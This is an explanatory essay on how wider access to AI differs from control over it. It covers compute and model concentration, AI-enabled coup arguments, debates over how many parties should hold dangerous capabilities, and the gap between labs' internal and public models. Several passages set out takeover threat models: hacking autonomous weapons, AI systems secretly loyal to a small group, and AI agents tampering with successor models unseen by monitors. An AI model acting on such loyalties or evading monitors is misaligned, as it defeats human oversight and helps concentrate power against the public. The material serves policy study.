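# Wider access to safe AI systems and the concentration of control over AI

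## What access, control and concentration mean

Access to an AI system is the ability to use it, study it, modify it or run it. Control over the system is the power to decide how it behaves, who may use it and on what terms, when that use ends, and what its makers build next. Access usually doesn't bring control, though people often talk as if it does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, serves around one billion users, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Using ChatGPT gives them no say in what it refuses to do, what it will cost next month or whether it will still be available. OpenAI decides these things, within whatever limits governments set. A few other organisations are in the same position, and it is not clear that another billion users would change that.

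### Taking access and control apart

Using a model means giving it tasks and getting results back. Most people do this through an app. Programmers do it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In both cases the model stays on the provider's servers, so this is called "hosted access". Studying a model means examining it closely enough to check its maker's claims about it, which usually takes more than a chat window. Modifying a model means changing how it behaves, such as by training it further on one's own data. To run a model independently, a person needs its weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and enough compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

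A provider can grant any of these without the others. An API customer can use a model without seeing its internals. People can run and modify a model with open weights, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, but they may not know how it was made. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025, 80 of which were released without their training code. Some developers also attach licences that allow research but forbid commercial use, so a company can have a complete copy of a model and no right to build a product on it.

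Control also consists of several powers. One is deciding what the model learns in training and which requests it refuses. Another is deciding who can use it, at what price and in which countries. A third is withdrawing it, which a company can do by choice or because a government orders it to. A fourth is deciding what to build next and whether anyone outside the company will get it. Different people can hold these powers. An official who can order a shutdown has control but no access, the opposite of the billion users' position.

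Access to use a model gives little protection against another party's control over it, as one small case shows. Programs reach a hosted model through endpoints, which work like addresses. When OpenAI changed the endpoints for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings. The applications' developers had ample access to use the model, but the decision to change the endpoints was OpenAI's.

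Concentration of control is the degree to which a few companies, governments or people make such decisions, and it can rise while access widens.

### Four things people mean by "democratising AI"

Companies that promise to democratise AI have mostly meant giving people access to it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings in AI companies' use of the phrase, and these can conflict.

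Democratising use means making AI easier and cheaper for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building it. One example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and money from the French government. Democratising profits means spreading the income from AI. One proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which a firm would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when those profits exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, say 1%. Someone could live on money from such a fund without using an AI model or having any say in what it does. Democratising governance, the fourth meaning of democratising AI, is the only one about control. It means bringing democratic processes into decisions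 about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

Divya Siddarth, a co-author of that paper, gives a slightly different list in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, a short policy page for the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. She keeps use, development and governance but replaces profits with benefits, a wider heading that includes shared compute and datasets as well as new kinds of company with a duty to distribute windfalls. She believes that very little progress on use and development is possible without matching investment in benefits and governance, but the page gives no data to support this. There is still a decent reason to believe at least the part about governance, since whoever grants use at their own discretion can also end it.

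Seger and colleagues argue that democratic governance might lead to less access. For example, few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using an AI drug-discovery tool themselves, and such a tool is easy to repurpose to find new toxins. A public that understood this might well vote to let only a few designated users run it and to make the resulting medicines available to everyone in need. Voters would then control the tool even though most of them couldn't use it. They could also choose to give everyone access. Seger and colleagues therefore hold that the value of spreading use, development or profits more widely depends on the interests of the people affected.

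That seems right, though it leaves the harder problem of who "the public" is for a model with users in most countries, and how that public would decide anything. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, try to measure progress with a "Democracy Levels" framework, which sets milestones for making decisions about AI more democratic. They cite as first steps Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the companies sought public input on how AI should behave. Each company chose to hold its exercise and could choose not to hold another, so it is fair to count these as consultation that falls well short of giving the public control.

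### Why safe access is so often revocable access

A good part of a general-purpose model's safety comes from the service around it rather than from the model itself. The provider monitors how people use the system and closes the accounts of those it catches trying to misuse it. If someone has found a new method of misuse, the provider can tighten the filter for all users the same day, and if the problem is bad enough, it can withdraw the model. The provider can take these steps only if the model runs somewhere it can reach.

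This is why Seger and colleagues treat restricted access as a safety measure. They describe several intermediate forms between a fully closed model and one that anybody can download, including gated access for approved people, hosted access, and downloads with some components held back. A developer can also release a model in stages, releasing larger versions after seeing what people do with the smaller ones. These arrangements keep some of the benefits of outside scrutiny and may lower the risk of misuse, but they sometimes fail. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them onto a public file-sharing network within about a week. Google researchers published a technique for copying artistic styles but kept the code to themselves, and one person reproduced it in eleven days.

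Where the restriction does hold, it gives the provider power over users. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the result as private governance, in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Terms of service can define what research is allowed, how long the firm keeps data and when it suspends an account. A provider that can cut off a would-be poisoner can cut off a competitor or a critic just as easily. An honest provider would build the same controls as a self-serving one, so examining the technology won't show which kind of provider is using it.

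Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. His article is a narrative review that measures none of these conditions, so it doesn't show how often all four occur together. The list is still useful because the first two conditions tend to come with a provider's success, while the last two are choices. A company could give reasons for a suspension and let someone independent hear the appeal while keeping its ability to suspend. Explaining a filter in detail helps people get around it, but the company would keep most of the safety benefit.

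Monitored access is also becoming the normal way to release a model. Stanford HAI found that API access was the most common type of release in 2025, used for 45 of 95 notable models, and that API-only releases have increased steadily since 2020.

### Who holds the compute and the models

Compute is the easiest part of the field to count, although what the count means depends on whether one asks who uses the chips, who owns them or where they stand. Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that five frontier developers, meaning makers of the most capable general-purpose models, were using this much at the end of 2025:

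| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top two is close to a guess. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10–15%. The rest went to other uses, such as smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose what people see in their feeds. This could change fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20%, and both were growing faster than the industry. If the two started at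 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. The essay presents this as a naive illustration, which assumes that somebody keeps paying for the chips.

By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They barely appear in the dataset behind these figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, because it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out.

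A developer that can cut off its users also depends on the companies that rent it computing power, and some of them are its rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, whose DeepMind division competes with it. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Contracts presumably make it hard for these suppliers to withdraw, but the developer still doesn't make every decision about its model's future.

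AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news site's report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

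The share of computing power owned by Chinese companies was just over 5% at the end of 2025, smaller than the share hosted in China. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, but even the top of the range wouldn't bring China near the American total.

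Counting models gives a less lopsided result. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. OpenAI made 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Companies alone produced 87, and universities alone produced one. However, Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, and a company that releases many variants will score higher than one that releases a single better model, so the count measures activity more than power. Usage is probably a better guide to power. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper and increasingly close in performance.

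One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all leading AI chips, no matter who designs or buys them.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists have a standard measure for this sort of thing, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each holder's share of whatever is at issue, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one holder has everything and 1/n if n holders have equal shares, so ten equal holders give 0.10. Squaring gives large shares more weight than a simple count of holders would. Four firms with a quarter each score 0.25, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, which is slightly under two for the unequal firms. Competition authorities usually write the shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

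They apply it to sales. Nothing prevents applying it to a power, as long as one can say who holds what share of it, and then access and control can have separate scores. Imagine ten organisations, one of which has developed a powerful model. Under four different arrangements the scores come out like this:

| Arrangement | Use | Power of withdrawal | Others whom one decision can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
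| The developer alone uses the model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All ten use the developer's hosted model equally | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Two equal providers, both under one government, serve all ten | 0.10 | 0.5 by company, 1.0 by government | 4 by company, 10 by government |
| Each of the ten runs a private copy of open weights | 0.10 | 0.10 for today's model, 1.0 for the next | 0 today, 9 for the next |

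Most people would call the move from the first arrangement to the second democratisation, and for use it is. The score for use falls from 1.0 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten users. The score for withdrawal doesn't change, but withdrawing the model now affects more organisations. When only the developer used the model, switching it off harmed nobody else. Now nine other organisations have presumably built their work around it, and that work would stop if the developer switched it off.

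A second provider helps if customers can switch. If two of the ten organisations are providers, and each serves itself and four others, each has half of the power of withdrawal and the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. But if the same government can order both to stop, that government holds all of the power, and the score counted by government is 1.0 again. Open weights spread the power because each organisation can switch off only its own copy, which gives a score of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. This applies only to the model they already have. If only the developer can afford to train its successor, the developer alone decides whether the other nine ever get access to it.

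The analyst chooses whether to treat companies or governments as the holders, and that choice can determine the result. Applied to the five developers' median compute, the index gives about 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that five equal holders would score, which makes the frontier look competitive. Applied to the owners of the world's AI chips, with Google holding a quarter and the other four large owners sharing 46%, it gives a lower figure, at least about 0.12, because the pool now includes everyone's chips. Applied to the countries where the chips ended up, it gives about 0.53, above the 0.50 that two equal holders would score. These are rough calculations using figures from slightly different periods, but refining them would not close the gap between 0.12 and 0.53.

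Even the score by country needs care, because a chip's location doesn't determine who can give orders about it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where it operates. Switzerland has nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain when counted by headquarters but only one when counted by place of operation, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by place of operation. They warn that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. The 1.0 by government in the example therefore assumes that the government has the legal authority to stop both providers and the political will to use it.

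The index also doesn't measure how hard a provider is to replace. Two services can produce a score of 0.5 whether customers can switch between them in an afternoon or each took years to build into a hospital's records. The index can also miss shared suppliers. Marciniak points out that models which look like alternatives may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, in which case ten sellers with a score of 0.10 could all lose service at once. Finally, the index doesn't show whether the holder of a power must give reasons or answer to a court, so a provider with a legal duty to keep serving its customers scores the same as one that can drop them at will.

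The score also doesn't account for what the model can do. A monopoly on a mediocre poetry generator and a monopoly on the best tool for finding flaws in other people's software both score 1.0. This matters most in the first arrangement, where only the developer has the model. Some researchers worry that a small group with sole use of a capable enough system could use it to seize a state. That risk doesn't show in the table, where the arrangement looks almost harmless because nobody depends on the developer.

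## How exclusive access to advanced AI concentrates power

A coup normally needs the help of many people, any of whom can refuse. A general needs soldiers who will follow him and other officers who will stand aside, and a president who wants to rule without a parliament needs officials to carry out the orders. The strongest case for sharing advanced AI is that a small group might not need this help if it had a capable enough system and nobody else had a comparable one.

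In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that exclusive access to advanced AI concentrates power. Their report was published by Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI. They use "exclusive access" to mean that one person or small group can use a powerful capability that nobody else has. They also worry about AI systems that openly obey a single leader and systems secretly loyal to someone, and they think exclusive access makes both easier to create.

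### From sole use of a model to control of a state

The argument assumes AI much more capable than any that existed when the argument was made. This AI would outdo the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. By one estimate, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system day and night by 2030. That would put more labour into military research and strategy than the whole world does now.

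If everyone had systems like this, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because other people could use theirs to resist. The argument therefore depends on only a few groups having them, and Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Training is getting more expensive, and by one estimate the largest run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals. A government might merge the remaining projects into one for security. Any developers left would probably not release their systems' best hacking or weapons-research abilities, and would delay releasing even the less dangerous ones.

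Access could then narrow inside the company. In 2025 many employees could use the newest models, sometimes with few of the usual safety restrictions. As models became more dangerous, a company would have good reason to limit what its staff could do with them. But its chief executive could demand an exemption, and a head of state could demand one on national security grounds. Once AI systems could do the research, the company would also need fewer human researchers, who are best placed to notice something wrong. Its leaders might be able to hide how good the system was, since no rule in 2025 required developers to disclose what their internal models could do.

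The group's next step would depend on which ability it had. With superhuman hacking, it could break into many of the army's autonomous weapons at once, disable some and command the rest. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the weapons, because they might share the same flaws. With superhuman weapons design and automated factories, it could build its own force without workers who might report it. With superhuman strategy, it could win elections, exploit legal loopholes and remove the checks on its power one at a time. The group might not have to defeat the whole army. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters have succeeded with a few battalions by keeping other forces from intervening.

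Some of these steps are much more plausible than others. Hacking an army's weapons gives someone an army only if machines already do much of the fighting. Building a secret force takes robots and factories as well as clever designs. The strategic route needs much less equipment, but Forethought concedes that it isn't clear how large an advantage AI will have over people in strategy. The argument is a chain of plausible claims that no experiment has tested as a whole.

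The early steps toward a coup, though, could happen without anybody wanting one, because cost, security and ordinary caution could put the best systems in a few hands. Forethought suspects that many of the people who might seize power would try only if they happened to be in a position to do so. If so, preventing exclusive access could prevent some attempts that even thorough screening for ambitious executives would miss.

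### Power without a coup

*Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes slower routes to concentrated power. Large projects have always required winning over a large workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An organisation with enough AI workers could carry out projects of that size without persuading many people that they were a good idea.

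Automation could also weaken a government's reasons to look after its citizens. Healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax, so even a cynical government has some interest in their welfare. If AI companies provided most of the government's revenue, that interest would shrink. Elections might continue, but technology could change so much between them that votes would have little influence on what matters.

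80,000 Hours illustrates the loss of independent information with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's models forecast economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of these are weaker models from Apex and its rival, and they give persuasive arguments for it.

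Nearly everyone in this story can use AI, but that does nothing to restrain Apex. Access to equally good models from an independent developer would help, because outsiders could check the forecasts. It would help much less with jobs and tax, because access to a good model doesn't restore bargaining power to people whose labour has lost its value. Sharing models is therefore a better answer to the coup argument than to the economic one.

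Hadshar doesn't treat any of this as inevitable. Automated AI research might stall or let slower developers catch up, and competition might keep good models available to consumers. She also points out that a few people who took over one government would still be far from making all the important decisions in the world.

### Who should hold a dangerous capability

A chart in Forethought's report compares the risks of a coup and of proliferation according to who can use a dangerous capability. Proliferation here means the capability reaching terrorists or hostile states. The report advises most strongly against having a single holder. A developer that tries to give nobody access by training the model to refuse everyone could still create a single holder, if one person finds a way around the refusals.

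For most capabilities, Forethought thinks public release carries negligible risk. For the dangerous ones it recommends several trusted holders, with more than one party watching how they use the system. The details differ by capability:

| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and autonomous weapons | A limited group, under several government bodies including the legislature | Nobody can build or command a large force alone |
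| Cyber | People who secure critical systems first, others later | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors | Nobody can plant a hidden loyalty that the others are unable to detect |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Nobody gains an overwhelming political advantage |

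In the military case, Forethought mainly wants to share control. A legislator on an oversight committee never needs to use a weapons-design model, but does need the power to stop others from using it. In the strategy case, letting others use the AI provides the protection, because an opposition party with an equally good AI adviser can anticipate the government's moves and respond to them.

The cyber advice relies on timing, and programmes for vetted cyber defenders follow a similar logic. But finding a flaw to fix it looks just like finding one to exploit it, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor even defensive work. Auditors also need access, because if the developer's AI is far better than theirs, it may be able to hide things they cannot find.

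Forethought thinks trusted holders of strategic AI should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives, or at least be able to see how those people use it. Having a copy of the same model isn't always enough. If the model gives much better answers when it uses more computing power, a president with a data centre has greater access than an opposition party with a small monthly computing allowance.

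### The argument for fewer holders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the danger of proliferation. It compares dangerous AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments try to keep from terrorists by controlling the materials. For AI, this would mean tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into publicly available models.

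The case for restricting access is strongest where attacking is easier than defending. If someone uses a biological design tool to make a new pathogen, a thousand responsible laboratories with the same tool can't recall it. They may help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Wider access then raises the chance of a disaster without adding much protection.

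However, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the attempt. They are not arguing for a single holder, and they and Forethought could probably agree that there should be more than one, but disagree about how many.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that non-proliferation, which limits who may build or hold capable models, itself concentrates power. Everyone else depends on the few organisations allowed to have these models, and a flaw in one model can affect a great many people. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the restrictions would last, since the necessary knowledge spreads and the cost of matching an existing model falls. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws so that an attacker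 who gets a model can do less with it.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights gives them some support. A failed restriction can be worse than none, because it keeps a tool from law-abiding defenders until attackers get it. But resilience is easier to build against some attacks than others. A company can install a software patch overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. The reply is therefore stronger for cyber tools than for biological ones. Even a short restriction can be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

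### How many holders would be enough

An invented example shows why the number of holders matters so much. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous capability has a 0.5% chance of misusing or leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which gives 4.9% for ten holders and 99.3% for a thousand.

Holders of advanced AI can also check one another. Suppose there are n holders, one of them tries to seize power, and each of the others has an independent 50% chance of stopping the attempt. The chance that all of them fail is 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. Any holder might make an attempt, so the expected number of successful attempts, relative to the number with a single holder, is n × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹.

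| Holders | At least one misuse or leak | Nobody stops a given attempt | Successful attempts, relative to one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Adding a second holder gives no net protection here, because it doubles the number of possible usurpers and halves each one's chance of success. The next several holders give much more protection, and by the tenth, 98% of the original danger of a successful takeover is gone. The remaining 990 holders add leaks and almost no further protection.

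The best number of holders depends on how harmful a takeover would be compared with a leak. Suppose each holder also has a 0.5% chance of attempting to seize power. If a successful takeover does ten times as much harm as a leak, expected harm is lowest with six holders. If it does a hundred times as much, the best number is ten. If the two are equally harmful, a single holder is best, because each new holder raises the risk of a leak more than it lowers the risk of a takeover. So someone who thinks takeovers are far worse than leaks will get a fairly stable answer of about six to ten holders, but someone who doubts that can reasonably reject sharing altogether.

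These numbers depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If all ten rely on one cloud company or answer to one government, the other nine might either all resist an attempt or all fail to. If the chance that they resist is still 50%, the expected number of successful attempts by the ten holders is five times what it would be with a single holder. Forethought sees the same problem in military procurement. An army may buy from several suppliers, but if they all design their weapons with one developer's AI, that developer might be able to subvert all of them.

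Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on leaks. If all ten holders use the same security system, and either all of them leak or none does, the chance of a leak stays at 0.5%. This helps when a single leak is enough to do the damage, but it's a poor reason to let ten supposedly separate holders depend on one supplier.

The 0.5% risk will also vary between holders. A sensible selector would start with the most careful organisations, so the hundredth holder would probably be riskier than the third. The risk also grows over time: if it is 0.5% per holder per year, the combined risk from ten holders reaches about 39% over a decade. Good monitoring could lower these figures. If it cut each holder's risk to a tenth, the combined risk from a thousand holders would fall from 99.3% to about 39%, which is still far too high for a tool that can kill millions of people.

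Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. A provider can cut off a user who misuses a hosted model the same day, but nobody can recall stolen weights. The harm also depends on how well others with the same capability can respond. They can use a leaked hacking tool to find and repair the flaws it exploits, and they can use a strategic adviser to expose a manipulative campaign. A biology tool helps them much less against a pathogen made with it. These differences largely justify Forethought's separate advice for each capability, because the 50% in the example might be realistic for political strategy but far too optimistic for biology.

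### The gap between laboratory models and public ones

A milder form of exclusive access already exists, since developers use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public, and never release some of them. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

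In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to estimate the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models. He compared them day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after accounting for the rollback of Fable, a public model, for part of that time. It is hard to tell from index points what an insider could do that an outsider couldn't. The estimate may also understate the lead of the most senior people, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller group may have had it earlier.

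The same delay matters more when models improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. At that pace, a four-month delay leaves the public as far behind as an eight-month delay did before. But METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so the equivalent delay could be anywhere from about four and a half months to nearly a year.

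Outsiders can't easily check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason and perhaps a good safety reason, but the removal leaves the public unable to tell how far behind it is.

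Insiders can also use more computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, compares a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory, which uses 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), with the roughly 3 million available over the same period to a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan. The subscriber would be at a disadvantage even with the same model. The comparison illustrates Forethought's point about computing power, but it is not a survey.

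### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic deliberately widened the gap, at least temporarily. Its head, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's output. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

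Some news reports confused Anthropic's release pause with its separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Only the release pause directly adds to insiders' advantage, because it keeps finished models from the public, while the training delay postpones a model that nobody has yet.

Two other measures reduce that advantage. Johnson reports that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company tested it and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already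 moved.

The 14-day waiting period is short, though. If a model takes two months to reach the public, Anthropic's researchers can start using it to build a successor more than six weeks before the public can use it at all. Amodei proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can be used to help build the next one. That would eliminate the researchers' head start when release takes two months, but executives could still use the model for strategy during the wait.

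In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes effort that the leading company could spend on its next one, and risks a political reaction if the model threatens people's jobs. He thinks the rule would make progress visible to governments and prevent extreme concentration of power inside the leading company.

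Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public must also be too dangerous to build its own successor. If monitors can't catch a user making a biological weapon, he says, nobody should trust them to catch AI agents tampering with the next model. This argument is persuasive about models that might act against their developer's wishes, but weaker about deliberate misuse. Public release exposes a model to millions of people, some of whom will try thousands of ways around its safeguards, whereas a company can choose and watch its employees. A model might therefore be reasonably safe for 500 researchers to use but unsafe to release to everyone, and the more dangerous it is, the more it matters who those researchers answer to.

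Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now doubt there is any safe way to release the strongest models they use internally. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Keeping a model for internal use gives insiders the whole advantage, which not training it would avoid.

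Those who welcomed Anthropic's measures focused mostly on safety and speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the group's model, because other research continues. Such short delays give outsiders little time to catch up.

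Lifland also supports Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block both public releases and internal use. Covering both matters because if a regulator could block only releases, the developer alone could use any model the regulator judged too dangerous.

Competition between developers limits the danger for now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company keeps its best model to itself, its rivals therefore have a similar model or soon will. But Amodei also argues that Anthropic can do more to move the industry towards safer practice if it leads, which gives even a cautious company a reason to want a larger lead.

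Patel's rule would close only part of the gap. He accepts that public models might have to refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up during the waiting period. The public would then get the model 90 days before its developer could use it to build a successor, but without its ability to do advanced AI research, which is the ability Forethought most wants employees and auditors to share.

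## Hosted access and the power of the provider

After a frontier model is released to the public, insiders are no longer the only people who can use it, but if access is hosted, they still run it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good example because Anthropic published a good deal about how it handles requests, and because three days after the release a US government order led the company to switch the model off for everyone.

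### One request, from account to reply

If a programmer at a Canadian company wants to use Fable 5 to look for faults in code, her company first needs an account, on terms that the provider sets and can change later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the model returned in July, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they had to use credits.

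Her request then passes through the filters. The provider decides what they block, and she has no say in it. Anthropic deliberately made Fable's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide safety margin also catches more of the harmful ones. A search for software flaws could easily fall inside that margin, since the classifier can't determine whether she means to fix them. If it blocks her request, the system notifies her and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

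The provider can also alter the model without telling anyone. At launch, Anthropic planned to limit Fable's usefulness for some AI research through hidden changes. Willison (2026) quotes the company describing the methods as rewriting the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or applying a light form of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These shares are small, but the organisations doing AI research include Anthropic's possible competitors. A researcher who got a weakened answer would probably have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

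*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped the secrecy by the next day, after an outcry. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng says the limits themselves stayed and objects that Anthropic used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. Users could protest only because Anthropic had announced what it was doing, and a provider that kept quiet might have weakened the same answers for months.

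Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, which gives it the power to monitor those customers. The Canadian company's requests might reveal what the company is building and which parts of its software are weak.

Finally, the user receives the reply if it passes the filters on the model's output. The same request may get a different reply tomorrow. After the June shutdown, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the same question could work on 10 June and fail on 2 July.

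### Watching the traffic and cutting people off

Political scientists have studied this kind of position in older industries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes economic networks as nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic passing through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

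Their clearest example of both is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and exclude other countries' banks. With internet communications, the United States could obtain information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that another country be cut off. Farrell and Newman therefore think a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home.

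Businesses create most hubs without any such purpose. New users tend to join services that already have many users, and some services become more useful as more people join. The operator of the busiest hub also learns the most from its traffic, which gives people another reason to connect to it. Once everyone uses one hub, a rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together.

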